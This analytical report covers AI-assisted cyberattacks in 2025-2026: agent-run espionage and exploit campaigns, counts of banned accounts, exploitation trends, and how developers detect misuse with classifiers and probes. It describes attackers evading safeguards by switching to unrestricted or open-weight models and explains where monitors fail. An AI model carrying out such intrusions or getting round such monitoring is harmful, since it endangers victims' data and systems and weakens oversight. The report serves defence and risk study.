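The Russian-speaking espionage group GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly ministries, embassies, defence bodies and arms companies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic says its findings match public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. A human chose each target. AI agents then registered web domains, sent phishing emails, watched for victims who fell for them, ran commands inside the victims' networks and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

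The group's most unusual system helped its malware evade antivirus software, which recognises much malware by features that security companies have already catalogued. Once a company catalogues a new malicious program, the attackers normally have to spend time and money rewriting it. GTG-20006's agents checked whether security products had started to detect the group's malware. If they had, the agents altered, rebuilt and rechecked it until nothing detected it, then placed the new version on servers, ready for the next victims.

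Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get round such detections faster than defenders can add them. That is probably right for defences that look for known files, but less clear for those that look for suspicious behaviour, because a rebuilt program may still have to do unusual things, such as copying an entire mailbox at once.

In its espionage campaign, the group took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies from a North African government's technology authority. It copied email from at least eight organisations. It also stole the software kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built. The group broke into at least three companies that run hotel wifi and sent malware to some guests. Anthropic cut off the group's use of Claude and shared what it had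 learned, but did not say how long the campaign had lasted.

### From flaws and fixes to working exploits

Anthropic describes GTG-10007 as an espionage operation by Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha. Two of them were undergraduates in a university computing school, and one was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. They targeted about 50 organisations and set up what Anthropic calls an "exploit foundry", in which agents searched for new flaws around the clock.

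The agents loaded the internal software of a security or network product and looked for likely mistakes. They wrote code to exploit each suspected flaw, ran it against the group's own copy of the product, and revised the code until it worked. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Agents often report flaws that turn out not to be real, but the group's own lab tests confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

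People improved the workflows, read the results and carried out many of the break-ins themselves, focusing on victims in China. The group copied student data from an education company and showed that it could change a retailer's live systems. It also obtained citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic banned the accounts.

GTG-10007 seems to have built working exploits with a few people and a commercial model, so it didn't need a leaked state tool like the one used in WannaCry and NotPetya. Network products are convenient targets because attackers can obtain the software and test exploits on it, which is much harder with a refinery's controllers.

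In the spring of 2026, Google found several established criminal groups planning to attack many organisations at once through a zero-day in a popular tool for managing computer systems over the web (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, 2026). The flaw let an intruder with a valid password skip the second identity check. Google told the tool's maker and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

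Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped to find the flaw and write the exploit, though it doubts that the model was its own, Gemini. The code contained many textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, both typical of AI-written programs. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the exploit. Google also points to the type of flaw, a logic error in which a programmer had built in an exception that contradicted the security check. Models that read code for meaning are better at finding such errors than older scanning tools, which mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of data.

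In November Google described a system called exploit_agent that needed still less human help. The system linked several AI models into a single workflow, which Google found on a server the operators had left exposed. It compared the code of popular web applications before and after a fix, worked out the flaw from the difference, then wrote an exploit and ran it, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for guessing passwords, keeping access to hacked websites and removing other hackers' malware.

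Criminals have long compared code from before and after a fix, which has usually required a skilled person. If a system can do it unattended, attacks can begin within hours of the fix and continue all night.

Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, described the exploit_agent attack as run by AI from end to end, with no human at any stage. Google claimed this only for the steps from finding the flaw to using it, and even for those steps, a note on the server called the setup a "pilot". People had built the system, and the victims' data suggests that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, Google predicted in the same report that sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks would emerge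 in the next three to six months, so it did not think that exploit_agent was already one.

AI-written exploits often fail. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online. But a system that tests its own code against live websites can easily discard the failures.

An earlier campaign, in August 2026, affected more organisations. Attackers used language models to test known flaws in PaperCut, an Australian program for managing printers, and to list targets. They then attacked hundreds of organisations that used the program, according to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*.

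### What other investigators found

The security firm CrowdStrike studied four unconnected groups active between May and August 2026. All four had left their AI attack systems in folders that anyone on the internet could open, which gave CrowdStrike evidence independent of any AI company's account. All four had used Claude, according to kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер*, so the findings support what Anthropic reported about its own model.

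| Group | Victims | How it divided the work |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers of Spanish and English | At least 15 health organisations in Argentina | One agent picked the next step from a plan written in advance, and a second carried it out |
| Probably Chinese speakers | Government bodies in two countries, and companies in Brazil and the United States | In one system Claude Code worked almost alone, and in another it shared tasks among specialised agents |
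| An attacker in Indonesia with little technical skill | Several Indonesian government domains and some companies | Claude Code followed 819 ready-made instruction files, and the human sometimes had to press it to continue |
| Russian speakers | An American supplier of customer-management software, its corporate customers, and one government domain | A single command started a seven-stage attack, with Claude Code choosing the methods |

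The Indonesian case is the best real-world evidence on how much AI helps beginners, a question RAND's trial could not settle. The attacker got into government systems using instruction files that anyone could download. But it is only one case, and CrowdStrike could not compare it with what the same person would have managed without AI. CrowdStrike did conclude that engineering complexity was not the main obstacle to running more attacks, because two of the groups used simple scaffolding and still broke into "numerous organizations" (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*).

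The largest campaign came in October. A Chinese-linked espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used an agent system called ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms providers and American defence and semiconductor companies. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike thinks about 140 of the attacks succeeded, but that it directly confirmed activity after the break-in at only nine organisations.

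The recovered transcripts show that a person wrote instructions in Chinese at the main decision points, and ARTEX's agents planned and carried out the steps in between, trying another route when one failed. In an attack on a Greek government body, the person gave the agent an old, stolen copy of a mail server's directory, which no AI model could have supplied. The agent found keys in it that still seemed to work, used them to pose as an administrator and read people's mail, and then reached the internal network.

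ARTEX could send more than 1,500 commands an hour, while a person typically sends up to 40. A person typing at full speed alongside it would account for less than 3 percent of the commands, so the 80 to 90 percent estimate for GTG-1002 is weak evidence of who was in charge. The planning agents in one intrusion read about 1.4 billion tokens. ARTEX ran mostly on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and reading that many tokens would cost about $17 at the price of DeepSeek V4-Pro in AISI's tests.

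Kaspersky, a Russian security company, examined a smaller attack on schools and universities in Africa and Latin America by apparently Chinese-speaking operators. They broke in by hand, looked around for about a day, then did nothing for two weeks before installing an agent system called CyberStrikeAI. The agent set up lasting access and examined the first machine within two minutes, then spent five hours mapping the network. A few days later, it moved to other machines, collected passwords and copied a database in under an hour. Installing the agent and taking over the network's most powerful accounts took three to four days.

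The security company TrendAI found CyberStrikeAI in a separate operation in October. That version had 44 agents for different stages, and the operator used it to check at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan, according to NDTV. Each organisation got a report in the same format with its own log of evidence, which suggests the process was automated. TrendAI investigated two other operations in which people did more of the work. In one, a human used a model to plan attacks and build tools, and stole property records, passwords and email. In the other, an experienced hacker used AI mainly to write scripts.

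CyberStrikeAI was a free tool for testing a company's own security. Its Chinese developer, ThreatBook, withdrew the open-source version in November after criminals used it, but copies are still available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

### An agent that failed where its operator succeeded

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reconstructed one agent's decisions almost step by step. A Chinese-speaking hacker had used a phone messaging app to give a task to the agent, which ran on a DeepSeek model. The agent later started a file server in the wrong folder and exposed the hacker's tools, target lists and logs to the internet.

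In a session on May 7, 2026, the agent chose a serious known flaw in a program for building AI applications. It downloaded a public exploit, found 84 copies of the program online and identified one that seemed vulnerable. The attack failed because that copy lacked the settings the exploit needed. The agent decided that the whole product was a poor target and looked for a more common one.

The agent compared ten families of software and chose a tool for automating office tasks, with about 647,000 copies visible on the internet, 25,209 of them in China. It sampled roughly 100 of the Chinese copies, checked about 40 and found three running a vulnerable version. The exploit failed again, this time because the web forms it relied on required a login. The agent scanned more than 50 other copies without finding a form that didn't require a login, and the recovered log ends there.

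Working by hand, the same hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. The hacker was also more persistent than the agent, and returned to a Malaysian government body over several days with adjusted settings. Unit 42 argues that the agent came close and would have succeeded against targets with weaker settings. That seems fair, but most real defences consist of ordinary settings like these, and the agent did not find a way round them.

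The hacker also tried Western models. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules and that it had disabled an account it believed was the hacker's. The hacker relied instead on DeepSeek, an alternative that open-weight models give attackers. These events took place in May, before the strongest open models in AISI's tests came out, so the agent's failure is a poor guide to what a similar setup could do by December.

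### How close the cases came to mass harm

The cases come closest to two of the four routes, repeated extortion and attacks through a shared supplier. GTG-50014 used both, and its affiliates reached about 200 customers through one software company and thousands through another. But the Change Healthcare attack became a billion-dollar disaster mainly because the company had to shut down, whereas the ShinyHunters affiliates copied data and left the services running, so customers could keep working.

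An attacker with administrator rights over a supplier's cloud systems may be able to delete data as easily as copy it, so the damage depends heavily on what the attacker wants. In these cases, the extortionists wanted their victims to pay, and the spies wanted to stay unnoticed. None of the named campaigns included an attempt to destroy systems on a large scale.

One hacktivist came closer to sabotage. In the spring of 2026, a French speaker whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back. The hacktivist also used tens of millions of stolen records to build a dark web site where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. The site could expose those people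 to violence without damaging any machines, so a threshold based on property damage would not count it.

Hospitals have been among the victims from the start. The 2025 extortionist stole from healthcare providers, and CrowdStrike's first group stole passwords from Argentine health organisations and medical records from at least one of them. A Chinese-linked group also ran a major campaign against American medical facilities, using hacked cloud accounts to host its own AI model, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. In November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX against healthcare and energy organisations since at least August. Published accounts of these cases describe theft and intrusion, but not an AI agent shutting down patient care. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare and the earlier hospital attacks had worse effects than any of these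 cases.

There is less evidence of AI-assisted attacks on control systems. TrendAI (2026) reported that Iran-aligned attackers tampered with fuel-tank gauges at US sites in the first half of 2026, but it described the attacks as "hands-on" and did not mention AI. No public account seems to describe an AI-assisted attack that damaged industrial equipment or cut off an essential service. Vapor Panda's American targets included organisations in the nuclear sector. CrowdStrike reported spying rather than sabotage there, but the group could keep its access for a later crisis.

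In the nearest case, the ShinyHunters affiliates broke into an energy company and claimed they could remotely control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic reported this as the attackers' claim and did not say how many chargers were involved. A typical home charger draws about 7 kilowatts, so an attacker would have to switch nearly 29,000 chargers at once, all in use, to change demand by 200 megawatts, the amount Kyiv lost in 2016. Even that would not necessarily cause a blackout, because grid operators keep reserves for sudden changes. If the claim was true, though, the criminals had reached physical equipment by stealing ordinary company logins, without the months of study that the attackers in Ukraine needed.

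None of the named campaigns released malware that spread by itself. In another case, Google saw Chinese-linked spies who used AI tools also deploy Shai-Hulud, a name best known from a worm that spread through open-source code packages in 2025. They used it to control hacked machines and steal passwords, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI and exploit_agent can reach many victims quickly, but unlike a worm, each depends on servers that the attackers control, so defenders can stop an attack by cutting those servers off.

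The attackers in these cases also didn't use the strongest models available. Anthropic found no hacking with its Fable or Mythos models in the period it covered, and most of the other known attackers used DeepSeek or ordinary versions of Claude. These cases therefore show more about what attackers could do with widely available models in mid-2026 than about what they could do with a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards.

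## Counts and trends across many attacks

Counts across many attackers come closer than even a long list of notable cases to showing what most attackers do with AI and whether they are becoming more dangerous. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an analysis done for Anthropic, has the most detailed count. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026.

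### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Anthropic's automated detectors and investigators found the accounts. Guru and colleagues chose these 832 from a larger set of banned accounts because they knew enough about each to classify what its user had done. The sample therefore probably leaves out many people whom Anthropic stopped early, and it cannot be used to estimate how many Claude users were hacking.

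The team summarised each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. That is an average of nearly 17 observations per account, and the median account used 16 techniques, so the team seems to have counted each technique once per account. If so, the data show the variety of help that attackers sought but not how often they sought it.

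| What the user sought help with | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a hacked machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most of these attackers used Claude for programming help while preparing their attacks. Only 54 of the 832 used it to move through a victim's network.

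### A risk score that adds

Anthropic also gave each account a score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of three parts: the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed to the harm the user wanted, and the actual or potential damage. The SaferAI model instead multiplies its factors.

SaferAI wanted to estimate expected harm, which should be zero if any factor is zero. Anthropic wanted to identify users who deserve attention even when it can see only part of what they are doing. In an invented example, an account scores 9 out of 10 for intent, 8 for the model's contribution and 0 for damage, because its user has built working malware but Anthropic knows of no victim. Multiplying the scores gives 0, while adding them gives 17. The same problem arises with a beginner who has no clear wish to harm anyone but, while experimenting with a coding agent, ends up with an exploit that can spread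 by itself.

A high score, however, does not mean an attack is likely to succeed. Two accounts can also reach the same total, one because its owner is skilled and the other because Claude helped a great deal.

### Why lateral movement marked the riskiest accounts

The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. No other technique predicted a high score as well. Asking for malware is a weak signal, since two thirds of the accounts did it and some of that malware may never have reached a victim. But someone who needs help moving between machines is usually already inside a network.

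This result comes partly from how Anthropic built the score, which rises with damage and with the model's contribution. Both are naturally higher when the model is working in a live network. The link is still useful for deciding which accounts to investigate first, but it does not independently prove that these 54 attackers did the most harm.

Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), so it accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation. The number of techniques was no better a guide, with a correlation of 0.27. A model can supply skills its user lacks, and using 16 techniques, which might have suggested a well-funded group five years ago, is now ordinary.

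GTG-1002, the espionage group from 2025, received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because its scaffolding let Claude link the stages of an attack and choose the next step. ATT&CK has no entry for this ability, so an analyst who counts only techniques will miss it.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Users also shifted towards seeking help with work inside networks. Searching for user accounts on a victim's system became 8.9 percent more common and automated data theft 6.2 percent, while developing attack tools became 12 percent less common. These shifts are small next to the jump in risk ratings. Many accounts may have been just below the medium-risk threshold, so a slight rise in scores was enough to move them above it. Guru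 and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed.

### A public record of 289 attacks

Anthropic's data covers only Claude. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public record, draws on reports from AI developers, security firms, governments and the press. Its founder, the security writer Daniel Miessler, announced it in a newsletter in November (Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*). By November 17, 2026 it held 289 reports of attacks since 2023, with three grades of evidence:

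- **Confirmed (146 reports):** the AI developer, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that attackers used AI, and has evidence such as recovered prompts.
- **Strong (110):** a credible security firm or agency infers it from traces such as AI-written code.
- **Suspected (33):** AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own claim.

The record also separates attacks in which AI only assisted a person from those in which it did some of the attack work itself.

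| Year | Reports | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 | 45% |

In 25 of those 92 cases the AI ran the attack on its own, and in the other 67 it was semi-autonomous.

The early years are not quite comparable with the later ones. About ten of the 27 entries for 2024 involve faked voices or video, such as a call from a fake chief executive, and an AI has little chance to run such an attack by itself. Without them, the figure for 2024 would still be 0 of 17. One announcement can also add several entries, as in February 2024, when all five were state-linked groups that OpenAI and Microsoft exposed together. Only 57 of the 289 reports have two or more independent publishers.

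Miessler also tracks 154 free, open-source hacking scaffolds. Investigators have seen 14 of them used in real attacks, by 26 groups, and have tied seven to confirmed breaches. The number seen in attacks may be low because attackers prefer a few popular tools, or because investigators often can't tell which tool was used.

### What attackers typed

Cisco's research group Talos had more direct evidence from the logs that coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor keep of users' requests. Some hackers accidentally left their logs exposed online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). In *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, Biasini and colleagues (2026) found three main uses in these logs: writing malicious software, running criminal campaigns on a larger scale, and looking for software flaws.

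Safeguards did little to stop them. Most of the attackers got what they wanted without sophisticated tricks, and one switched to an unrestricted version of a model. In another case, a model objected to helping someone flood websites with traffic, but the tools were already finished.

Talos also found that skill largely determined what attackers achieved. Novices got programs that worked but did little, and they could not improve them, while experts built sophisticated tools. This does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's weak correlation, because Anthropic scored how worrying the AI's contribution was, while Talos judged how good the results were. A novice can rely heavily on a model and still end up with poor malware.

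The security firm Gambit read exposed logs of 28 chat sessions between the ransomware gang Aur0ra and a Cursor agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5. One of its analysts guessed that the agent made the gang 30 to 50 percent faster, according to *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX's Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (Satter, 2026). This estimate is consistent with the speed-up for technical participants in RAND's trial. In SaferAI's model, a gang that spent all the saved time on more attacks of the same kind would cause 30 to 50 percent more harm per year.

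Those chats date from April and May. By October, a Chinese-speaking hacker was leaving nearly all the work to agents, which tried more than 1,200 websites and broke into over 100, according to Reuters' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*. The researcher who watched the campaign estimated that it cost roughly $5,000 in AI use, or about $50 per break-in. When a person only has to write fewer than a hundred characters of instructions, the number of attacks depends mainly on the budget. This was one campaign against mostly e-commerce sites, so breaking into a hospital or a power company could cost much more.

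### The race between attackers and fixes

Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, estimates how long attackers take to exploit a flaw, counting from the day its fix comes out. The average was 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024 and about −7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). A negative number means that, on average, attacks began before a fix was available.

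A negative average does not mean that attackers beat the fix every time. If they exploit one flaw 60 days before its fix and two others 18 and 21 days after theirs, the average is minus 7 days, though two of the three victims had more than two weeks to protect themselves. Like IAPS's average, the reported figure covers only exploited flaws.

AI is also not the main reason for the fall up to 2025. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant concluded that 2025 was not a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI (Kutscher, 2026). Criminals have become faster in other ways too. The median time between one group breaking in and passing the access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes this to gangs coordinating in advance instead of selling access on underground markets.

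Different measures show attackers exploiting software flaws faster, but their figures differ. For 2018, IAPS gives 2.3 years and Mandiant gives 63 days, partly because IAPS counts from a flaw's publication and Mandiant from its fix. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* uses the median time until the American cyber security agency CISA adds a flaw to its list of exploited ones, which fell from 8.5 days to 5.

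Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) has counts that run further into 2026. The monthly figures below combine numbers from Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

| Average per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
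|---|---|---|
| Flaws that attackers exploited | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days among them | 8 | 11 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates high risk | 2.3 | 9.4 |

Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, more than the 127 in all of 2025. Much of the rise in zero-days came from August, which had 22. Without that month, the monthly average would be nine or ten, not far above the 2025 level. Exploits of known flaws, however, more than doubled, from under three a month to nearly seven. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to quickly turn fixes and published details into exploits, but it has no direct proof of this for most of the flaws.

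Defenders are finding far more flaws as well. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. VulnCheck, a security company, found a 563 percent increase in disclosed flaws in Google's Chrome browser and suspects that AI tools caused it. Attackers exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, so most of this work removes weaknesses before attackers use them.

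However, some of the flaws that AI finds are very attractive to attackers. Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered let an intruder run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26 percent of the others. An AI research agent called Hacktron discovered one in BeyondTrust's remote-access products. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its publication, and five more were doing so within a week. Google regards this pattern as an early indicator rather than an established trend.

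These figures show that AI helps defenders find flaws, but not how many days it saves on repairs. Google has AI tools for finding and fixing flaws, so writing fixes may well get faster, but installing them remains the slow part. An organisation that installs fixes once a month has about a three in four chance of still being exposed a week after a fix comes out.

The PHP flaws, in software behind more than two thirds of websites, show that attackers can now exploit a flaw before a fix is published, even when defenders use AI. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that several researchers found the flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol in October 2026. One team heard about the problem on a Friday, found the same flaw that night with its own AI tools, and helped test the repairs. PHP's security team planned to publish the fix the following Wednesday, but Amazon reports that attackers were already using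 the flaw on Saturday.

Attackers still have plenty of time once they are inside a network. The median intruder in Mandiant's 2025 investigations went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11. The increase came largely from long-running spying. GPT-6.2 Astra typically got through AISI's hardest test network in less than a day.

### Why the counts can mislead

The number of reports rises when there are more attacks, but also when investigators get better at noticing them. Suppose attackers carry out 1,000 AI-assisted attacks every year, and investigators write up 5 percent of them one year and 11 percent the next. The published total rises from 50 to 110, although the number of attacks hasn't changed. The public record grew by the same factor of 2.2 between 2025 and 2026.

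Shares, such as the 45 percent of reports in which AI did attack work, are more reliable than counts, because a general improvement in detection raises both the number of AI attacks found and the total. Shares can still mislead if one kind of attack is easier to notice or more newsworthy. Google has found that agent frameworks currently gain speed but lose stealth, according to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* (2026), so investigators probably catch a larger share of these attacks than of careful ones run by hand. An attack by AI alone is also more likely to make the news.

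Each AI company sees only its own users, and nobody sees those who run open-weight models on their own servers. Talos's logs have a similar gap, since they come mostly from people who used commercial models and were careless with their files. The companies' view of their own users is also getting worse. Google found underground shops that route customers' requests through pools of stolen AI accounts, so a hacker can look like an ordinary business customer.

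Some counts may instead be too low. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that its zero-day totals can change as researchers discover past incidents, so the count for the latest months may still rise. Companies also differ in what they count. Rapid7 found 146 exploited flaws in 2025 among the more severe ones alone, more than Google's total of 127. MIT, which keeps a database of AI incidents of all kinds, advises readers to treat its trends as indicative because reporting is voluntary. The same caution makes sense for all of these figures. A steep change in several independent sources probably reflects something real, but a modest change in one source may not.

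### The trends to watch

Only some of these numbers are relevant to the risk of catastrophe. The total number of attacks could double through small thefts without making a billion-dollar loss much more likely. The following trends matter more because each is tied to the odds of a large attack or the damage it would do.

| Trend | Where it stands | What a further rise would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers who use AI inside victims' networks | 6.5% of Anthropic's sample used it for lateral movement, and overall risk ratings rose, up to March 2026 | More attackers can get from one machine to a whole organisation |
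| Attacks in which AI does some of the work itself | 45% of reports in 2026, up from 16% | One group can attack many victims at once |
| High-risk flaws that attackers exploit | 9.4 a month, up from 2.3 | More ways into many organisations before they install a fix |
| Victims reached through one supplier | Hundreds or thousands in the largest AI-assisted cases, but as data theft | One shutdown could stop all of them |
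| AI-assisted damage to control systems | No public case | The main barrier to deadly attacks is giving way |

The lag of open-weight models is another indicator, but unlike the others, it is a bad sign when it falls. Haigh estimated in December that the lag was four to six months.

The first three trends measure how many attacks there are and how often they succeed. All three are clearly rising, though Anthropic's sample ends before the strongest models of 2026 came out. The last two trends concern the damage from a single successful attack, which is the most uncertain factor in the risk models, and the evidence on them has changed much less. *What happened in Black October?* (Wilson, 2026), a review of that month's attacks, found no radical shift so far in the scale of the damage hackers can do.

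Wilson's own list includes an apparent exception, the theft of $6.3 billion in digital currency from the exchange Binance at the end of October. The loss was several times the billion-dollar threshold, and many blame a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. But the review offers no evidence that AI made the theft possible, and a loss of money does not stop hospitals or power stations from working.

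Britain's NCSC warned late in 2026 that hackers are highly likely to use AI over the next two years to attack critical infrastructure faster and on a far larger scale. If that starts to happen, the first sign would probably be a change in what attackers do with the kinds of access they can already get. One confirmed case of AI agents deliberately shutting down a major supplier or a power company, even for an hour, would be a stronger warning than another doubling of thefts.

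## Signs that an attack is being prepared or under way

Trends show whether the danger is growing, but someone has to notice a particular attack in time to stop it. A warning sign is an observation that makes an attack, or a rise in the risk of one, seem more likely. Hardly anyone sees every stage of an attack. The company that runs the attackers' AI model may see them build their tools, while the victim usually sees nothing until the attackers try to break in.

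### What AI developers see

A company that runs a model on its own servers can see a user's current and past requests and which tools the model is using. Some of this evidence appears before an attack begins. Two thirds of the accounts in Anthropic's sample had sought help with malware, which attackers mostly write before they enter a network. Guru and colleagues also found that 80 percent of the accounts had used Claude Code, so Anthropic could see the agent's commands as well as the user's questions.

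Developers can't read millions of conversations, so they rely on automatic detectors called classifiers. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories, such as ordinary programming and ransomware development. It scores every request, and if the score passes a set limit, the system can block the request or flag the account for a person to review.

A probe reads the model's internal activity instead of the text. A language model turns each word of a request into a long list of numbers and changes those numbers at each of its many layers. Researchers record these lists while the model handles thousands of harmful and harmless requests, and look for weights that make the weighted sum of the numbers high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. Suppose a layer produced only three numbers, 2, −1 and 4, instead of the thousands in a real model, and the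 weights were 0.5, 1 and 0.25. The sum would be 1, so a probe with a limit of 0.8 would flag the request.

A probe takes very little extra computation because it uses numbers the model already computes. It may also catch a request in unusual wording or another language, as long as the model represents it in a similar way internally. But it can miss an attack unlike any in its training examples. Neither kind of detector can identify a user's intent, because a security tester and a thief who ask for the same network scan produce the same text and much the same internal activity in the model.

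An account's history helps reveal an attack. Any administrator might ask for a list of the machines on a network, but few would then try one stolen password on all of them, look for the backups and package the customer database, all in one night. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic is developing signals to detect such patterns, including agents that carry out many steps alone or choose a new route when one fails. Some attackers also leave a written record of their purpose. According to Anthropic, the espionage group GTG-10007 saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions so that its agents could resume their work.

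Attackers who lose one account usually open another, so investigators look for whatever they reuse, such as a server address, an instruction file or a list of targets. Anthropic linked about 70 fake news sites to one operator because they shared a hosting setup, though this was an influence campaign rather than a hacking case. The ShinyHunters affiliates were harder to connect because Anthropic had only their shared methods and aims, which are weaker evidence than a shared server.

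Legitimate testers need a way past these controls. On its most capable models, Anthropic blocks clearly prohibited work, such as ransomware development, as soon as a user requests it. Its Cyber Verification Program lets approved defenders continue with work that attackers also do. This should reduce false alarms, but the program can only check who people are and what they say they do. For example, the ShinyHunters attacker who claimed official rewards from extortion victims could have listed those rewards on an application.

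### Why most alarms are false

Because attackers are a tiny share of all users, even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent users. Suppose an AI service has 10 million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to attackers, and its detector catches 90 percent of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. (These numbers are invented.) The detector would flag 900 attackers and about 10,000 innocent users, so only about one alarm in 12 would be correct.

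If a reviewer needs half an hour for each alarm, the 10,900 alarms take about 5,450 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for three people. The company could add an automatic check of each flagged account's history. If that check keeps 90 percent of the flagged attackers and clears 99 percent of the flagged innocent users, 810 attackers and 100 innocent users remain, so nearly nine alarms in ten are correct. However, the company would then miss 190 attackers instead of 100. In practice, more innocent users would remain, because both checks would tend to flag security testers.

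Planned catastrophes are even harder to detect. If only ten of the 1,000 attackers were planning one, the original detector would flag nine of them, along with about 10,000 innocent users and almost 900 ordinary criminals. A general hacking alarm therefore can't identify the most dangerous people without more specific signs.

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) reports a real example of a very low base rate, the share of true cases among everything a detector examines. The researchers ran a honeypot, a fake server that exists only to attract attackers. It contained text meant to make a language model reveal itself, and they also timed the replies. In about three months the honeypot logged 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight possible AI agents, or about one agent per million attempts.

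AI agents are far more common now, but defenders also have far more traffic to sort. Amazon's decoy network, MadPot, records about 2 billion interactions a day, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026). At that volume, a test that wrongly flagged one interaction in 100,000 would produce about 20,000 false alarms a day.

### What a network under attack sees

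An AI agent works faster than a person can type. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) describes an intruder on one of Amazon's decoys, which imitated a server that offers tools to AI agents, including one for fetching cloud passwords. The intruder asked for the list of tools and used the password tool correctly 348 milliseconds after reading the descriptions. It tested the fake passwords within ten seconds. In 12.7 minutes it carried out 94 actions with no syntax errors and tried five ways of getting data out. About a quarter of the actions came less than half a second after the one before, and the longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the intruder changed its approach.

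The attack ran at about 440 actions an hour, 11 times the 40 commands an hour that a busy human hacker sends. Amazon reasoned that a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools and would probably have made a typing error. A fixed script could have kept up the pace but could not have used tools its author had never seen. Still, Amazon has only moderate confidence that this was an autonomous agent.

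A defender can set an alarm that goes off when an employee's account does more in a minute than a person could. Backup programs and other automatic jobs also work at that speed, so the defender needs an accurate list of which accounts belong to people.

Agents also make odd mistakes. The security company Sysdig studied a break-in in which someone used cloud keys from a public storage folder to gain full administrator control in under ten minutes, according to HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time*. The intruder tried to enter accounts that did not exist, some with numbers made of ascending or descending digits, and each attempt left an entry in the logs. Sysdig thought an AI model had made these accounts up. It also thought a model had written the intruder's script, partly because of how the script handled errors.

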